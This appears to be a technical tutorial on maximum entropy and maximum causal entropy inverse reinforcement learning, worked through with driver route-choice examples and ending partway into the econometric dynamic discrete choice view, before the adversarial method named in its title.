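# Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Adversarial IRL (AIRL): How They Work, Why Training Is Hard, and Their Limits on Human Behaviour

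## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number that scores each thing an agent does, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem for control engineers in 1964, and economists developed their own version, called structural estimation, in the 1980s. In computer science, Ng and Russell (2000) derived three early IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

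Inferring a reward from behaviour is useful partly because rewards are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane, distance from the kerb and much else. Although both Abbeel and Ng could drive, neither believed he could write down the weights for these factors. Inferring a reward is also useful scientifically, because a reward inferred from people's choices is a model of what those people want.

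Maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL), introduced in 2008, assumes that the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its reward. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), introduced in 2018, keeps that assumption but replaces exact planning with adversarial training between a policy and a classifier. Both methods use terminology from earlier work.

### A city as a decision process

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the original method for drivers choosing routes, which makes route choice a convenient running example. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice affects the next.

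A *state* is the driver's situation, here the road segment the car is on. An *action* is a choice available in that state, here a turn onto a connecting segment. The Pittsburgh map has over 300,000 states and about 900,000 actions. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in a state leads to each possible next state. They are trivial on a plain road map, where a given turn always leads to the same street. If the state also included traffic, the same turn could lead to a clear road or a jam.

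The *reward* is a number for each state, or for each action in a state. For drivers it is negative and combines time, fuel, stress, safety and other factors. The destination is a state that the car never leaves and where the reward is zero. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Route models can set γ to 1 because trips end.

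A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance left 70% of the time at this junction and straight on 30%. A policy and the dynamics together give every path a probability. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a product over steps:

p(path) = I(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

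Here I(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀, aₜ is the action at step t, and T is the dynamics. The policy's expected return is the average, over all these paths, of the discounted total r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return.

A *demonstration* is a recorded path of the *demonstrator*, the person or system whose behaviour the researcher observes. A *rollout* is a path produced by running a policy, in the world or in a simulator. In the Pittsburgh study, the demonstrators were 25 Yellow Cab drivers, whose GPS records covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. To turn the GPS points into states and actions, Ziebart and colleagues fitted them to the road map and cut them into about 13,000 trips. Before any learning began, they discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops.

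The IRL problem is then easy to state. Given the states, actions, dynamics and demonstrations, find the reward that best explains the demonstrations.

### Copying actions or inferring a reward

*Behavioural cloning* uses the demonstrations as labelled examples to train a classifier that predicts the driver's action from the state, without inferring a reward. It needs no road map, planning or assumption that the driver was pursuing a goal.

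The weakness of behavioural cloning is that errors compound. Suppose the copied policy has a small probability ε of making an error at each of T junctions. An error puts the car on streets no demonstration covered, where it may keep choosing badly until the trip ends. If it does, an error at the first junction leads to bad choices at T junctions, one at the second to bad choices at T − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is roughly εT²/2. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, list this quadratic growth among the drawbacks of cloning.

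Abbeel and Ng measured something similar on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. Their mimic copied the demonstrator's action wherever one had been recorded and moved at random everywhere else. IRL came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the mimic needed. However, the test favoured IRL because the hidden reward was an exact weighted sum of the features given to the algorithm, which may not be true of a real driver's reward.

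A reward is also much smaller than a policy. The best turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a table of policies needs a separate entry for every destination. For Pittsburgh that would be 300,000 destinations times 900,000 turns, or 270 billion entries. A table of rewards needs only 900,000, because the modellers assume that a street's reward does not depend on the destination. If the reward is a weighted sum of road features, it needs only 22 weights, one for each feature in the Pittsburgh data. On Google's graph of 200 million states, this difference determines what is feasible. The engineers compute each road's reward once, store it, and use an ordinary graph search to find the best route for each request, whereas they would have to evaluate a learned policy at every step of every route.

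The more interesting advantage of learning a reward is that it can still be used when the environment changes. Suppose the city closes a bridge. A policy copied from last year's drivers still sends cars towards it and doesn't indicate what those drivers would do instead. With a reward and the new map, a planner can compute the detour. Arora and Doshi (2018) make the general point in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable without changing the reward.

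Economists rely on the same property. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had varied so little that researchers could not tell from past data how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict what those consumers would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. This result comes from a simulation, and its accuracy depends on how well the preferences were estimated.

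### Matching feature expectations

How would one tell whether an inferred reward is any good, when nobody can look up the true one? Abbeel and Ng found a way around the question. Assume that the reward is linear in some measured features of the state:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The features φ might be miles of motorway, miles of local road and left turns, and the weights w are what each is worth to the driver. Because averages of sums are sums of averages, the weights come out of the expectation:

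expected return of π = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the average (discounted) total of each feature along the paths the policy produces. A researcher can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging these totals over the recorded trips.

Now take any policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's. The difference between the two returns is

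|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for every weight vector of length at most 1. The true weights are one such vector, so the policy does as well as the demonstrator, to within ε, by the demonstrator's own standards. Nobody has to know what those standards are.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng start with an arbitrary policy and look for the weights under which the demonstrator outscores that policy by the widest margin. They compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and repeat the search against all the policies collected so far. They stop when the margin falls below ε, at which point some mixture of the collected policies comes within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectations. The sufficient number of demonstrations grows as k log k, where k is the number of features, and does not depend on the number of states, which matters for a city with 300,000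 road segments.

"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also tested its algorithm on a simulated motorway, where one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm produced a policy that did the same, and the recovered weight on collisions was positive. The match was loose in places, with the driver spending about 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy about 32%. There was no true reward to score against, so the researchers picked each policy by inspection and judged success by eye.

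The result depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the reward differs from that sum by a bounded amount in each state, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the bound. For example, a driver might take a longer route for a view of the river, but the model has no feature for scenery. The learned policy can then match the driver's mileage and turns and still choose a route without the view the driver wanted.

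### What the data leave open

Matching feature expectations leaves two things undetermined, the policy and the reward.

Different policies can match the same feature expectations. Suppose a commuter drives to work ten times, five times by a 10-mile motorway route and five times by a 6-mile route through back streets. The average trip has 5 motorway miles and 3 local miles. A policy that always takes a mixed route with 5 motorway miles and 3 local miles matches these averages exactly, even though the commuter has never taken that route. So does any policy that sends equal shares of trips along the motorway and the back streets and the rest along the mixed route. All of these policies earn the same expected reward under any reward linear in the two mileages, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for each of them, but they give very different forecasts of tomorrow's route. Ziebart and colleagues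 objected that earlier work offered no way to choose among such policies, and proposed using the most random distribution over paths that still matches the observed feature expectations.

The reward is underdetermined in a different way, because many rewards make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ambiguity between more plausible rewards is a bigger problem. Suppose a second commuter with the same three routes takes the motorway every day. That choice is optimal whenever the penalty for a local mile is more than 1⅔ times the penalty for a motorway mile, so the record of this commute would be the same whether the true ratio was two or twenty. On another trip, where the motorway means a detour five times as long as the local road, a ratio of two would favour the local road and a ratio of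 twenty would favour the motorway.

Records of more trips would narrow that range, but not to a single reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. With |A| actions in each of |S| states, a policy has |S| × (|A| − 1) free probabilities, since those in each state must sum to 1, while a table of rewards has |S| × |A| entries. Even if the dynamics and the discount factor are known, the researcher must therefore fix one number per state by assumption. This freedom corresponds exactly to shaping, which adds a term built from a function of states and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Gleave and Toyer also raise the practical concern that some candidate rewards differ only in states the demonstrator never visited, so the policies they imply differ exactly where there are no demonstrations to check them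 against.

Leaving the reward undetermined is harmless for imitating behaviour in an unchanged city, because the guarantee above holds even without the right reward. It matters once somebody closes the bridge or changes the tax, when a reward was supposed to be more useful than a copied policy.

Ng and Russell recognised in 2000 that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and suggested picking the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from all others. Margin methods such as Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich's *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006) require the demonstrated behaviour to score higher than every alternative by a set amount. Real drivers miss turns and care about things that no feature records, so there is often no single reward that makes what they did clearly better than every alternative.

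## The maximum entropy distribution over paths

Many policies can match a demonstrator's feature expectations. MaxEnt IRL chooses among them using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. Under this principle, the best choice is the most random distribution that fits the known facts. Ziebart and colleagues applied it to whole paths, taking the average feature totals of the recorded trips as the known facts. Any less random distribution would favour some paths without support from those totals.

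### From matched features to an exponential

Entropy is a measure of randomness. For a distribution P over paths it is

H(P) = −Σ P(path) log P(path)

which is zero when one path is certain and log n when n paths are equally likely. Write f(path) for the feature totals along a path and f̃ for their average over the recorded trips. The problem is then to

maximise H(P) subject to Σ P(path) f(path) = f̃ and Σ P(path) = 1

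The standard tool is Lagrange multipliers, which add each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number. Here there is one multiplier for each feature, collected in a vector θ, and one more, λ, for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(path) to zero gives

−log P(path) − 1 + θ · f(path) + λ = 0

and solving for the probability gives

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(path))

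The constant λ is absorbed into Z, the *partition function*, which adds up the exponentials over all paths between the origin and the destination so that the probabilities sum to 1. The multipliers θ act as reward weights, and θ · f(path) is the path's total reward. The exponential form follows from matching averages with maximum entropy, so it needs no separate assumption about drivers' psychology. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

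The commuter in the earlier example split ten trips evenly between 10 miles of motorway and 6 miles of back streets. MaxEnt matches the average mileages by giving a probability of one third to each of these routes and one third to the mixed route of 5 motorway and 3 local miles, which the commuter has never driven. Someone who used all three routes equally would have the same average mileages, so telling the two drivers apart requires another feature, such as the number of changes between motorway and local roads.

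Gleave and Toyer justify this cautious forecast by considering the worst case. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is minus the log of the probability it gave to whatever happens. The forecast of equal thirds has an expected penalty of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 whatever the commuter's true habits are, and any other forecast has a higher expected penalty if the true habits are equal thirds. Equal thirds is therefore the safest choice for someone who knows only the averages. It can still do worse than another forecast. If the commuter alternates between the motorway and the back streets, a forecast of half for each has a penalty of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

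### Fitting the weights

The derivation fixes the form of the distribution and leaves θ to be found. The usual statistical method is maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the recorded trips most probable. The average log-probability of those trips is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(path) f(path)

The gradient of the average log-likelihood is the observed feature average minus the average expected under the current weights. If drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, fitting raises the weight on motorway miles. At the maximum, the two averages are equal, which is the original feature-matching constraint. Matching features with maximum entropy is therefore the same calculation as fitting the exponential model by maximum likelihood.

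Consider two routes to the same place, one with a toll. The only feature is 1 on the toll route and 0 on the free route, so

P(toll) = exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1)

Drivers pay the toll on 30% of trips. At θ = 0 the model predicts 50%, and the gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Adding the gradient gives θ = −0.2, where the predicted share is 45%. Two more steps take θ to −0.35 and then −0.46. The steps shrink as the predicted share approaches 30%, and θ settles at ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85.

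A search of this kind cannot get stuck on a false peak, because L is concave. In the toll example, its second derivative is −P(toll) × (1 − P(toll)), which is never positive. With many features, the matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance of the features under the model, so L is still concave. (Ziebart and colleagues call L convex, which is true of its negative.) This result requires deterministic dynamics and a reward linear in the features. Gleave and Toyer point out that replacing the weighted sum with a nonlinear reward keeps a gradient of the same kind. However, the feature-matching justification and the guarantee of concavity no longer apply.

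A concave function can reach its maximum at more than one point. In the commuter's case, weights of −3 per motorway mile and −5 per local mile give all three routes a reward of −30, while weights of 0 and 0 give all three a reward of 0. Both sets of weights predict a probability of one third for each route, so MaxEnt does not select a single reward here, although it does select a single distribution over paths.

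The likelihood can also have no maximum at any finite θ. If none of 100 recorded trips uses the toll road, every decrease in θ makes the record slightly more probable, so the fit never converges. Exact matching is unreasonable in this case anyway, because if the true share were 1%, a sample of 100 would contain no toll trips more than a third of the time. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that allowing some error in each average is equivalent to subtracting from the log-likelihood a penalty proportional to the size of that average's weight. With an allowance of two percentage points, the toll example has a finite solution, at a predicted share of 2% and θ ≈ −3.9. The 2008 experiments used an optimiser that has a similar shrinking effect on the weights.

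The amount of data needed to estimate the feature averages grows only slowly with the number of features. For features scaled between 0 and 1, the standard bound that Ziebart and colleagues use requires about 1,360 independent trips to estimate 22 averages to within 0.05, with 95% confidence that all are that close. Doubling the number of features adds about 140 trips.

### What a fitted weight means

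Perfect optimisation can't easily explain a driver who takes a toll route on 30% of trips. An optimal driver always takes the route with the higher reward, so they would mix the two only if the rewards were equal, and equal rewards don't explain why the split is 70 to 30. MaxEnt treats the less common choice as less likely instead of impossible. Gleave and Toyer note that, in the wider family of entropy methods, any set of demonstrations the demonstrator could have produced has a nonzero probability, even if no interesting reward makes all of them optimal.

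This tolerance makes the scale of the reward matter. Doubling every reward would not change an optimal driver's choices, but doubling θ to −1.69 lowers the predicted toll share from 30% to about 16%. A weight of −0.85 therefore measures dislike of the toll relative to the randomness of the choices. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in their review of route models in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that larger rewards with proportionally more noise would produce the same data.

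The weight also includes the effect of every other difference between the two roads. Suppose the toll road saves ten minutes. The drivers might dislike paying by 0.85 and be indifferent to time, or dislike paying by 2.85 and value each minute saved at 0.2. Both pairs of weights fit this record equally well, and only trips with a different trade-off between toll and time can distinguish them.

Economists call the path formula the *multinomial logit*. They usually assume that each driver picks the best route, and that choices look random because the modeller cannot see every factor, such as a meeting that makes one trip urgent. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, identify the 2008 model with the *recursive logit*, which transport researchers developed independently and Fosgerau and colleagues published in 2013.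 Although the formulas are the same, the two interpretations lead to different forecasts when conditions change. Clearer signs should reduce the toll trips if they are careless mistakes, but will make little difference if the trips are urgent. Both interpretations fit the 30% share equally well, so the fit does not show which is correct.

MaxEnt also tolerates random lapses better than shared mistakes. If most drivers wrongly believe that a bridge is closed, the fitted reward will wrongly imply that they dislike it. Tran and colleagues warn more generally that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

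### Expected visits without listing paths

The gradient contains an average over all paths, and a real map has far too many to list. Pittsburgh's road network has about three exits per road segment, so there are roughly 3³⁰, or 200 trillion, sequences of 30 turns from any starting point. The algorithm works with states instead. Given the expected number of visits to each state under the model, it can multiply each state's features by that number and add up the results.

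The calculation has a backward pass and a forward pass. A small network with three routes from A to B, as in an example by Ziebart and colleagues, illustrates both. Route 3 is a direct road. Routes 1 and 2 share a road from A to a junction C and then separate. The direct road has a reward of −2 and every other road has −1, so each route totals −2.

The backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each state s, the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths from s to the destination. Every such path begins with some action a, leading to a next state s′, so the sum satisfies

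Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) × Z(s′)

with the sum running over the actions in s. At the destination, Z(B) = 1. Two roads lead from C to B, so Z(C) = 2e⁻¹ ≈ 0.74. From A, the direct road contributes e⁻² and the road to C contributes e⁻¹ × 2e⁻¹, so Z(A) = 3e⁻² ≈ 0.41. Dividing each action's contribution by the state's total gives the action's probability:

P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) × Z(s′) / Z(s)

At A, the driver heads for C with probability 2/3 and takes the direct road with probability 1/3. At C, each road has probability 1/2.

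The forward pass starts with one driver at A and uses these probabilities to calculate expected visits. The expected number of visits to C is 2/3. The expected number of trips along each road from C to B is 1/3, the same as for the direct road. On a larger map, the algorithm repeats this step for each move and adds up the expected visits to each state. Both passes take time proportional to the number of road connections multiplied by the number of steps, regardless of how many paths those connections form.

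Nothing is lost by working with turns. Along route 1, the product of the action probabilities is

[e⁻¹ Z(C) / Z(A)] × [e⁻¹ Z(B) / Z(C)] = e⁻² / Z(A) = 1/3

because Z(C) cancels and Z(B) is 1. Tran and colleagues give the general version of this cancellation for undiscounted trips with deterministic dynamics. A driver who follows the action probabilities at each junction produces exactly the exponential distribution over whole paths.

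The same sums can predict where someone is going. Suppose a driver has travelled from A to some point X, and a researcher wants the probability of each possible destination d. Bayes' rule gives

P(d | trip so far) ∝ P(d) × Z(X to d) / Z(A to d)

where P(d) is how common the destination is. For a simple case, let two equally common destinations each lie 5 units of cost from A, with a single route to each from A and from X. After the driver reaches X, one is 3 units away and the other 7. The ratios are e² and e⁻², so the first destination has a probability of about 98%. Maximum margin planning can predict a route but has no path probabilities to put into this formula.

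### Why the model compares whole paths

Earlier probabilistic methods based the probability of each action on the best path available after it. In the *action-based model* that Ziebart and colleagues compared with MaxEnt, this probability is proportional to the exponential of that path's reward. From A, the best path through C and the direct road both have a reward of −2, so each first move gets probability 1/2. Routes 1 and 2 both go through C and split its probability equally, so the three routes get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 although their rewards are equal.

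On the way back from B, all three roads leave from the same place. The direct road and both roads to C lead to equally good journeys, so the action-based model gives each route a probability of 1/3. Its forecast therefore depends on the direction of travel, even though the roads and rewards are the same. Researchers who label sequences of words call this problem *label bias*. Options on the same early branch split that branch's probability, so each gets a smaller share when there are more of them.

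The bias can even make the best route less likely than a worse one. The table compares the two models when the rewards are equal and when the reward for the last road of route 1 is 0.3 higher.

| Route | MaxEnt, equal rewards | Action-based, equal rewards | MaxEnt, route 1 better | Action-based, route 1 better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 40% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 30% | 24% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 30% | 43% |

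The shape of the map can also distort the preferences that a model infers from observed routes. Suppose that drivers have no preference among the three routes and use each on a third of trips. The action-based model predicts that half of them will take route 3, so it can fit the data only by giving route 3 a penalty of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. That penalty is almost as large as the dislike of tolls in the earlier example, and it comes entirely from the shape of the map. MaxEnt makes the opposite error if drivers choose between the two roads at A with equal probability, because it then gives route 3 a bonus of 0.69. Which model recovers the right preferences depends on how people choose, though MaxEnt predicted routes better in the Pittsburgh taxi data.

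An equal split between the three routes can also be unreasonable. Suppose C is within 100 metres of B, so that routes 1 and 2 differ only in their last street. Most people would say there are two ways to go, and a split close to 1/2 for the separate route and 1/4 for each of the overlapping routes looks more natural. MaxEnt still assigns two thirds of drivers to the shared road. A traffic jam there would affect both routes, but the model treats unobserved influences on different roads as independent and cannot represent a common influence on two whole routes. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) describes correlation between overlapping routes as a main challenge for path-based models. The recursive logit has the same weakness because it is equivalent to a path-based model that includes every path.

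Zimmermann and Frejinger consider this correlation crucial for accurate predictions and for interpreting the weights. Transport researchers have built extensions that allow for it, such as the nested recursive logit, but these models take longer to fit because their value equations are no longer linear.

### Loops and exact solutions

The backward pass is simple on the three-route network because no road leads back to an earlier junction. City streets contain loops, so the number of paths is infinite and Z may be infinite too. Ziebart and colleagues observed that Z can be infinite even when every road has a negative reward.

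Suppose a junction has one exit to the destination, with a cost of 1, and two loops around the block that return to the junction, with a cost of 0.5 each. Each extra lap doubles the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.61, so the total weight grows by a factor of 1.21 per lap and the sum Z diverges. If each loop has a cost of 1 instead, the factor is 0.74 and Z is finite, but under the model the driver still circles the block 2.8 times on average before leaving.

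Real drivers rarely circle the block, so the fitted weights penalise laps. According to the 2008 paper, the partition function Z must therefore be finite at the best weights if the recorded trips all end after finitely many steps. But Z can still be infinite during the search for those weights. At θ = 0, where the toll example began, every path has a weight of 1, so Z is infinite on a map with loops.

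The original algorithm dealt with loops by stopping after a large fixed number of steps, which makes its sums approximate. For the Pittsburgh experiments, Ziebart and colleagues also restricted the model to a smaller class of "reasonably good" paths, which saved time and excluded many loops. As Zimmermann and Frejinger explain, estimating a model on a selected set of routes can bias its weights unless the estimation corrects for the selection, a problem well known in transport research. Avoiding such sets was one of the main attractions of a model that covers all paths.

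The backward equations are linear in the unknown values Z(s), so a computer can solve them all at once, even with loops, without fixing the number of steps. Fosgerau and colleagues did this for the recursive logit. Zimmermann and Frejinger describe a later method by Mai and colleagues that handles all destinations with one linear system, which greatly reduces computation when thousands of trips end in different places.

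Solving for Z exactly also reveals weights for which Z is infinite. With a reward of −0.5 per lap, the equation for the junction is Z = e⁻¹ + 2e⁻⁰·⁵ Z, which gives Z ≈ −1.7. A sum of positive numbers cannot be negative, so the researcher knows to reject those weights. Cutting the sum off after 50 laps would give about 33,000, which could be mistaken for a valid answer.

The forward pass printed in the 2008 algorithm also swaps the current and next states by mistake, so visits spread against the direction of travel. The correct step multiplies the visits to each current state by the probability of moving from that state to the next one, then adds the results.

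## Causal entropy, random outcomes and the soft Bellman equation

When outcomes are random, a driver's path depends partly on luck, such as whether the motorway is clear or jammed. MaxEnt IRL assigns probabilities to whole paths, so it mixes the driver's choices with their random outcomes.

### Luck counted as choice

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with a reward of +2 or −2, each with probability 1/2. The gamble's average reward is also 0. The obvious way to extend the path formula to random outcomes, which Gleave and Toyer write out in order to warn against it, multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its outcomes:

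P(path) ∝ T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × exp(total reward)

The safe path has a weight of 1. The two gambling paths have a combined weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 3.76, so the formula gives the gamble a probability of 3.76/4.76, or 79%.

The formula assigns 78% of the total probability to the winning path, but even an agent that gambles at every opportunity can't win more than half the time. The error arises because the formula treats the random outcome of a gamble as something the agent can choose.

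Making the loss worse hardly changes the forecast. If the losing outcome is −100 instead of −2, the gamble's average reward drops to −49, but the formula still predicts that the agent takes the gamble 79% of the time. Gleave and Toyer use a similar example, in which a shortcut leads either to the goal or to a state with a reward of −100. They simplified it from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). They explain that under the path formula an agent can in effect choose an outcome of probability p in exchange for a reward penalty of −log p. At even odds the penalty is only 0.69, however bad the other outcome is.

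The error also distorts inferred rewards. Suppose the rewards are payments, the safe action now pays 0.5, and the researcher must infer the weight on money. A demonstrator who compares the average payments of 0.5 and 0, with a weight of 1, takes the safe action with probability e⁰·⁵/(e⁰·⁵ + 1), or 62%. The path formula never predicts more than 51%, whatever the weight. Fitting it to the demonstrator's average payment gives a weight of about 0.03, which wrongly implies that the demonstrator barely cares about money.

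### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), proposed a different measure of randomness for problems where information arrives over time. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts:

H(A‖S) = E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The double bar distinguishes causal entropy from ordinary conditional entropy, H(A | S), which conditions each action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. In the gamble, later states reveal the action, since only someone who gambled can have won or lost. An agent who gambles half the time therefore has a conditional entropy of zero and a causal entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

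Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of whole paths into the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions from each state and action to the next state. For the same agent, the paths have an entropy of 1.04, of which 0.69 comes from the choice and 0.35 from the gamble's outcome.

Maximising path entropy would therefore favour the gamble even in a model that kept the probability of winning at one half. The gamble would get a bonus of ln 2 for its random outcome, and the model would predict the gamble two thirds of the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this extra term as "bonus entropy" from the environment. Causal entropy leaves the term out, so the two actions have equal value and the model predicts each 50% of the time.

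### Deriving the soft Bellman equation

Maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE IRL) looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. As in the 2008 derivation, Lagrange multipliers θ turn the matching constraint into a reward r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). For a given θ, the policy then maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ))]

which is the expected return plus the causal entropy. The dynamics stay fixed, and only the action probabilities can change.

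It is easiest to solve this from the end of the trip backwards. At the last decision, let Q(a) be the reward for action a. The agent picks probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) [Q(a) − log π(a)]

With a multiplier η for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, setting the derivative to zero gives Q(a) − log π(a) − 1 − η = 0. So π(a) is proportional to exp Q(a), and dividing by the total gives

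π(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(a′)

This is the *softmax* policy. Putting it back into the objective makes the term in brackets equal to log Σ exp Q(a′) for every action, so that is also the value of the decision. At the decision before, the agent receives a reward now and then the average of these values over the possible next states. The same calculation applies at every earlier step, which gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

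V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

with the sum in the first line over next states and the sum in the second over actions. The first two lines together are the *soft Bellman equation*. The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes an optimal agent, has the maximum of Q(s, a) in place of the log-sum-exp. The two are never far apart at a single decision. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, notes that the log-sum-exp lies between the maximum and the maximum plus the log of the number of actions, so with three exits at a junction the difference is at most 1.10.

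The *soft advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures an action's value relative to the soft value of its state. By the third line, it equals the log-probability of the action, an identity that AIRL relies on heavily.

### A trip with traffic

Suppose a driver can take a local road for a reward of −2 or join a motorway that is clear half the time and jammed otherwise. If it is clear, the rest of the trip has a reward of −1. If it is jammed, the driver can stay on it for a reward of −5 or leave by a slip road for a reward of −3. Rewards are not discounted.

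The soft value of being in the jam is log(e⁻⁵ + e⁻³) ≈ −2.87, and a driver caught in it takes the slip road 88% of the time. The value of joining the motorway is the average over the two traffic conditions, ½(−1) + ½(−2.87) ≈ −1.94. The local road has a value of −2, so the driver joins the motorway with a probability of about 52%.

The path formula instead averages the exponentials of the two values and then takes the log. It predicts that drivers take the motorway 61% of the time. It also implies that drivers who join the motorway find it clear on 87% of trips, although it is clear on only half of all days.

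When each action has only one possible next state, the order of averaging and exponentiating does not matter, and exp V(s) equals Z(s) from the earlier backward pass. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) point out in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that MCE IRL is identical to the 2008 method in this case.

That means it inherits the problem with overlapping routes. Mai and colleagues addressed this by letting the weight on entropy vary between states, so that the soft value becomes μ(s) log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/μ(s)). In the three-route network, a weight of 0.1 at junction C and 1 at A lowers the predicted share of drivers on the shared road from 67% to 52%. They reported that their model recovered rewards and routes better than the standard one on taxi trips and a simulated grid. The model has additional parameters, which the researcher has to estimate or tie to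 features such as how much the routes through a state overlap.

Loops in the road network are easier to handle when γ is below 1. Each pass of the soft Bellman equation then shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions by at least a factor of γ, so repeated passes converge to a single solution. However, that solution can still predict unrealistic behaviour. In the earlier example of a junction with two loops around the block at a cost of 0.5 each, the undiscounted sum was infinite. At γ = 0.99, the junction has a finite soft value of about +19, even though every road has a cost. Nearly all of that value is entropy from future laps, and the model predicts that the driver almost never leaves.

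### Fitting the reward

MCE IRL fits the weights with a backward and a forward pass, as in the 2008 method, but the backward pass now solves the soft Bellman equation. The gradient is again the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the model's:

∇L(θ) = μ_E − μ(π_θ)

The same gradient comes from maximum likelihood. The log-probability of the actions on a recorded trip is the sum of their soft advantages, which the soft Bellman equation expands to

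Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ E[V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(sₜ)]

If the recorded outcomes follow the dynamics, the value terms of neighbouring steps cancel on average. What remains is

L(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − V(s₀)

where the expectation is over the demonstrations. The derivative of V(s₀) with respect to θ is the model's expected feature total, which gives the gradient above. For a linear reward V(s₀) is convex in θ, so L is concave even when outcomes are random.

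Gleave and Toyer note that the cancellation is only approximate in a finite set of demonstrations, because the outcomes may not match the dynamics exactly. In the gamble with a safe payment of 0, suppose demonstrators gamble 100 times out of 200 and happen to win 60 times. Their average payment is 0.2, but the model's average is 0 for every weight on money. The gradient therefore never reaches zero, and the weight grows without limit because of luck alone. Fitting the action probabilities directly avoids this. Both actions have a probability of 50% whatever the weight, so the demonstrations correctly provide no evidence about how much these people value money.

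### The same model in econometrics

Economists derived the soft Bellman equation earlier and in a different way. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of decisions, which is called a *dynamic discrete choice* model. The agent in this model always picks the best action. Each action has a reward r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a private *shock*, a part of the reward that the agent sees and the researcher does not.

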